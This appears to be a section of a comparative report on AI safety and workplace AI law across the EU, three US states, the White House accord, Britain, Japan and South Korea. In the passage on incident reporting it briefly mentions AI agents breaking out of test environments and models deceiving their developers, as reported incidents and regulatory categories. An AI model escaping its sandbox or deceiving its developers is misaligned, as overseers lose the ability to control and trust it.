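| | Courier for a delivery app | Clerk whose employer rates staff with AI | Driver of a forklift with AI brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU law | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
| When the AI rules apply | From December 2026, once in national law | December 2027 | By August 2028 |
| What the worker gets | Information, human review, a right to contest decisions | Information in advance, human oversight | Safety requirements for the manufacturer |

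A courier therefore has more say over an algorithm than a clerk with a permanent job, even though permanent employees usually have more protection. Whether this holds in practice depends on how well each country enforces the directive.

### What unions wanted

While governments were still negotiating the AI Act, unions asked for a separate directive on algorithms in every workplace. Their demands, published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, included negotiated solutions, a right to outside experts and a duty on employers to assess how AI affects working conditions. The Act contains none of these as a general right. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said in March 2026 that the Act had done little to ensure companies respect workers' rights when they introduce AI. After the deal in May, industriAll Europe concluded that workers' safety had become negotiable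 under pressure from industry.

The remaining gap in coverage is widest for ordinary employees. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that neither the AI Act, data protection law nor the Platform Work Directive covers every tool that manages people in conventional jobs. A scheduling program can handle personal data lawfully and still set impossible targets. The paper also cites a survey in which 42 percent of EU employers used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose.

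Unions now place their hopes in the Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. Parliament and the governments would still have to agree, and the machinery dispute suggests that employers would have influence at that stage. To answer the objection that consultation is costly, Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. This does not show that the same would happen in Ireland or Poland, because the sample is small and Germany is used to consultation.

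### Which governments wanted lighter rules

The AI Act is not by itself evidence that coordinated economies regulate AI more strictly, because it binds Germany, Denmark and Ireland alike. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but the AI Office in Brussels supervises their models, so even a lenient Irish authority could not soften the rules for those models. The Union is also a poor stand-in for coordinated economies, since 14 of its 27 members, mostly in Eastern Europe, are outside Hall and Soskice's classification.

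The positions that governments took are better evidence, because these did differ.

| Dispute | Governments for lighter rules | Governments against |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models, 2023 | Germany (coordinated), France and Italy (neither) | – |
| Delay of high-risk rules, 2025 | Germany and Sweden (coordinated), France (neither), Czechia (not classified) | – |
| Exemption for industrial AI, 2026 | Germany (coordinated) | Denmark (coordinated), Spain (neither), Slovenia (not classified) |

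The table includes only governments that took a public position, so where the right-hand column names no one, some governments may still have disagreed. Coordinated economies appear on both sides, and the largest of them, Germany, asked for lighter rules every time. Hall and Soskice's theory can accommodate Germany and Denmark wanting opposite things, but it needs to specify in advance which industries each country will protect.

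National institutions matter more in what each country adds to the European minimum. When the duty to inform workers begins in December 2027, an insurer in Dublin will have to tell its staff before it uses new AI software to rank them. An insurer in Cologne will have to do the same and then reach an agreement with its works council.

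## AI safety laws in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act binds both coordinated and liberal economies, while the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea each make their own rules. Comparing these four therefore shows more directly whether liberal economies regulate AI less than coordinated ones, or by different means. Hall and Soskice list the United States and Britain as liberal economies and Japan as a coordinated one, but they don't list South Korea as either. If they are right, the United States and Britain should have few rules or rely on disclosure and lawsuits, while Japan should work out guidance with its industry.

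### Three American states with one template

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding American rules come from states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. All three use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

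The laws cover general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller developer of such a model still has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

Training compute is fairly easy to define, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could build a more dangerous model and stay below the threshold. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, though it can only recommend changes.

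The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws do not cover software that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants or AI systems that replace workers.

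California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the penalties and starting dates for the Illinois act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates for the New York act.

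| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| New protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
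| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Fines for breaking a company's own rules

Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. The developer must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

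If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, California can fine the company up to $1 million for releasing a model without that test. No law requires the test itself. A rival that promised only to consider outside testing could not be fined for skipping it, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

California requires a developer to explain any important change to its safety framework within 30 days and bars it from misleading the public about catastrophic risks, so customers, investors and journalists can compare companies. Brookings describes this approach as structured transparency that builds evidence for later regulation.

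The fines alone are unlikely to deter developers. A $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $10 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same developer up to $300 million. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

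Lawsuits matter less than the theory suggests. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws give injured people no new right to sue. But California and New York leave existing legal remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and cite the developer's framework as evidence.

### What counts as an incident, and who would report it

The state laws may not require developers to report incidents in which AI agents break out of test environments, like those the European Commission is looking into. Anthropic had reported four such cases by September 2026, and Meta has disclosed one, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

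Under all three laws, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and clearly increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test and copies a company's data might not count under either rule.

Reports to the state are also confidential. Californians will get only a yearly summary without names, so they may never learn which company had an incident.

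Employees are often the first to know about a danger. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for complaints and tell the person who complained each month what they have done in response. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

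These rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees in New York also rely on general law, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Illinois adds its own protections and confidential channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

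The state laws give some employees a protected way to warn about disasters but no say over how their employer uses AI. SB 53 does give labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing centre, if the state funds it.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. In the version of SB 315 that the state senate passed, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. With access to unredacted documents, the auditor reports on whether the developer followed the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

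The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest. The audit also checks only whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

Developers helped shape these rules. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois lawmakers clarified who may act as an auditor and how to protect secret information after Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency agency raised concerns. Anthropic was the only company that spoke for developers, a role an industry association would probably have filled in Germany.

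Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Few large developers could afford to avoid all three, so the laws may work much like a national standard.

### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California passed SB 53 after the ban failed.

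President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the agencies would have to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. That is difficult while Congress has set no standard.

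In June 2026, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sought a compromise with a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care to the public and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous. A single federal law could therefore be weaker or stronger than the state laws it replaced.

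Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard has become possible. States have prepared for a federal standard. California can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. The Illinois senate's version allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

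### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers agreements with developers to laws. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on the review of frontier models because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. In June he signed a later version, which the administration described as voluntary collaboration (Fortune, 2026). When the White House presented its next agreement in September, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

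Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed that two-page accord on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the whole system. The controls should also prevent models from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

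The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company must now set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

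The accord commits the companies to having auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But under the accord the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, while Illinois also requires a public version. The accord sets no fine for a signatory that breaks its promise. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no new legal powers.

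California could make some of these promises enforceable. If a company copies the accord's controls into its published safety framework, the state can fine it for ignoring them. A cautious company might therefore leave them out.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. This looks more like German regulation than American regulation, except that no association can punish a company that fails to meet the standards. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are not among the six.

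### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain, the other liberal economy in this comparison, has relied on government testing. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether users can get round the models' safeguards.

Developers let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models voluntarily. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The British government has since signed wider cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are not legally binding.

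Under this system, officials can examine the models themselves, whereas Californian officials mostly read what companies write about them. But the institute can't demand access, order fixes or stop a release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. The institute could only tell the developers, who were free to decide whether to act.

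Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the promise, but the government had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines, apply their usual laws to AI in their fields.

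Britain may have influenced American AI safety law more than its own. At a summit it co-hosted with South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's legislators later made publication compulsory in SB 53, noting that the major developers already had such frameworks but did not all report consistently.

### Cooperation and guidance in Japan

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It created a headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, to draw up a national plan.

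Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and then advise or guide the companies involved. Existing laws on copyright, personal data and crime still apply to AI.

Government guidance in Japan can influence companies even though it is not legally binding. Suppose a ministry asks a Japanese electronics company to label AI-generated images. Japanese law forbids officials to punish the company for refusing. But the company has good reasons to agree, because it will need the ministry's goodwill for permits, research subsidies and future rules, and its competitors will probably comply.

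An American developer with few ties to Japanese ministries has less to lose than a Japanese company if it ignores their requests. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after users of its video generator Sora 2 produced clips with well-known anime characters. OpenAI had already promised to give rights holders more control, so it is unclear whether the request had any effect. The episode still shows how hard it is to rely on long-term ties when the most important developers are abroad.

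### Duties and small fines in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much closer to the EU's law than to Japan's. It combines support for the AI industry with three sets of binding duties:

- Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and label its output. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a clear notice.
- Providers of "high-impact" systems, such as those for medical devices, loans or hiring, must manage risks, explain results as far as possible and make sure that people oversee the system.
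- Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the American states.

Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives the government someone to deal with if the company has no office there. Japan's law has no such requirement.

The largest fine, 30 million won (about $22,000), applies to a company that fails to inform users, appoints no representative or ignores a government order to correct a problem. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt. The maximum fine is less than one-fortieth of California's, so a government order may matter more to a large company than the fine, especially if customers hear about the order.

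The Act does little for employees. Its duties fall mainly on companies that develop AI or sell it as a product or service. An employer that only uses someone else's program to screen applicants usually counts as a user, so it has few duties. The Act gives neither applicants nor unions a say over the program, so Korean unions seek one through bargaining.

### Binding force, methods and penalties

The table separates the American state laws from the federal accord because they have so little in common.

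| | Binding? | Scope | Method | Largest penalty | Provisions for workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Yes | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Disclosure; audits in Illinois | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Protection for some staff who report dangers (not in New York) |
| White House accord | No | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | None | None |
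| United Kingdom (end of 2025) | No | Frontier developers that agree to tests | Government testing | None | General whistleblower law only |
| Japan | A duty to cooperate, without sanctions | All AI | Guidance | None | None |
| South Korea | Yes | High-impact uses, generative AI and very large models | Disclosure, risk management and government orders | 30 million won ($22,000) | Duties on providers of hiring systems |

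These rules differ more in method than in the size of the penalties for breaking them. None creates a general right for injured people to sue a developer, and none gives employees or their representatives a vote on AI at work, even in Japan, where large companies often consult their enterprise unions about other changes.

### Type of economy, location of developers and constitution

The type of economy does not determine how strictly these countries regulate AI. California and Britain have the same type of economy, but California has binding rules while Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. Japan, the only country here that Hall and Soskice classify as coordinated, has the softest law. South Korea's business structure is similar to Japan's, but its law imposes duties and fines.

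The theory is better at predicting methods. The American states rely mainly on public disclosure, and Japan on guidance. But Britain's testing agreements and the White House accord also depend on cooperation between government and industry, which the theory associates with coordinated economies. Frontier AI may be a special case, because a government can negotiate with half a dozen companies even without strong industry associations.

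The location of the leading developers could affect regulation in two opposite ways, though neither explanation fits every case. A government might protect local companies from strict rules, as France and Germany tried to do for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. This fits the Trump administration's policy but not California's, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Alternatively, a government might regulate because it has power over companies on its territory. That would explain California's policy, but Illinois has the only audit requirement despite having no comparable developers, and Britain has not used its power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there.

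The explanation needs a rule for when each of these two versions applies, because without one it can be made to fit any case after the fact. Market size fits the states better, since a developer can't easily give up customers in New York or Illinois, wherever its engineers work. But Japan has more people than the three states together and still chose a law without penalties.

The American constitution helps to explain why the United States has both binding laws and a voluntary accord. States can legislate while Congress is deadlocked, and a president who dislikes their laws can't repeal them. But the constitution doesn't explain why only three states had passed such laws by July 2026. Constitutional structure also doesn't explain the contrast between Japan and South Korea, which both have a single national legislature. Britain's government had a large majority in a parliament that can pass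 almost any law, so the constitution didn't stop it from introducing the bill it had promised.

Party politics partly explains the American pattern. Democratic governors signed all three state laws, and a Republican president has tried to override them. But Democrats govern many states without such a law, and in Britain a centre-left government that campaigned for binding rules had not introduced any after a year and a half in office.
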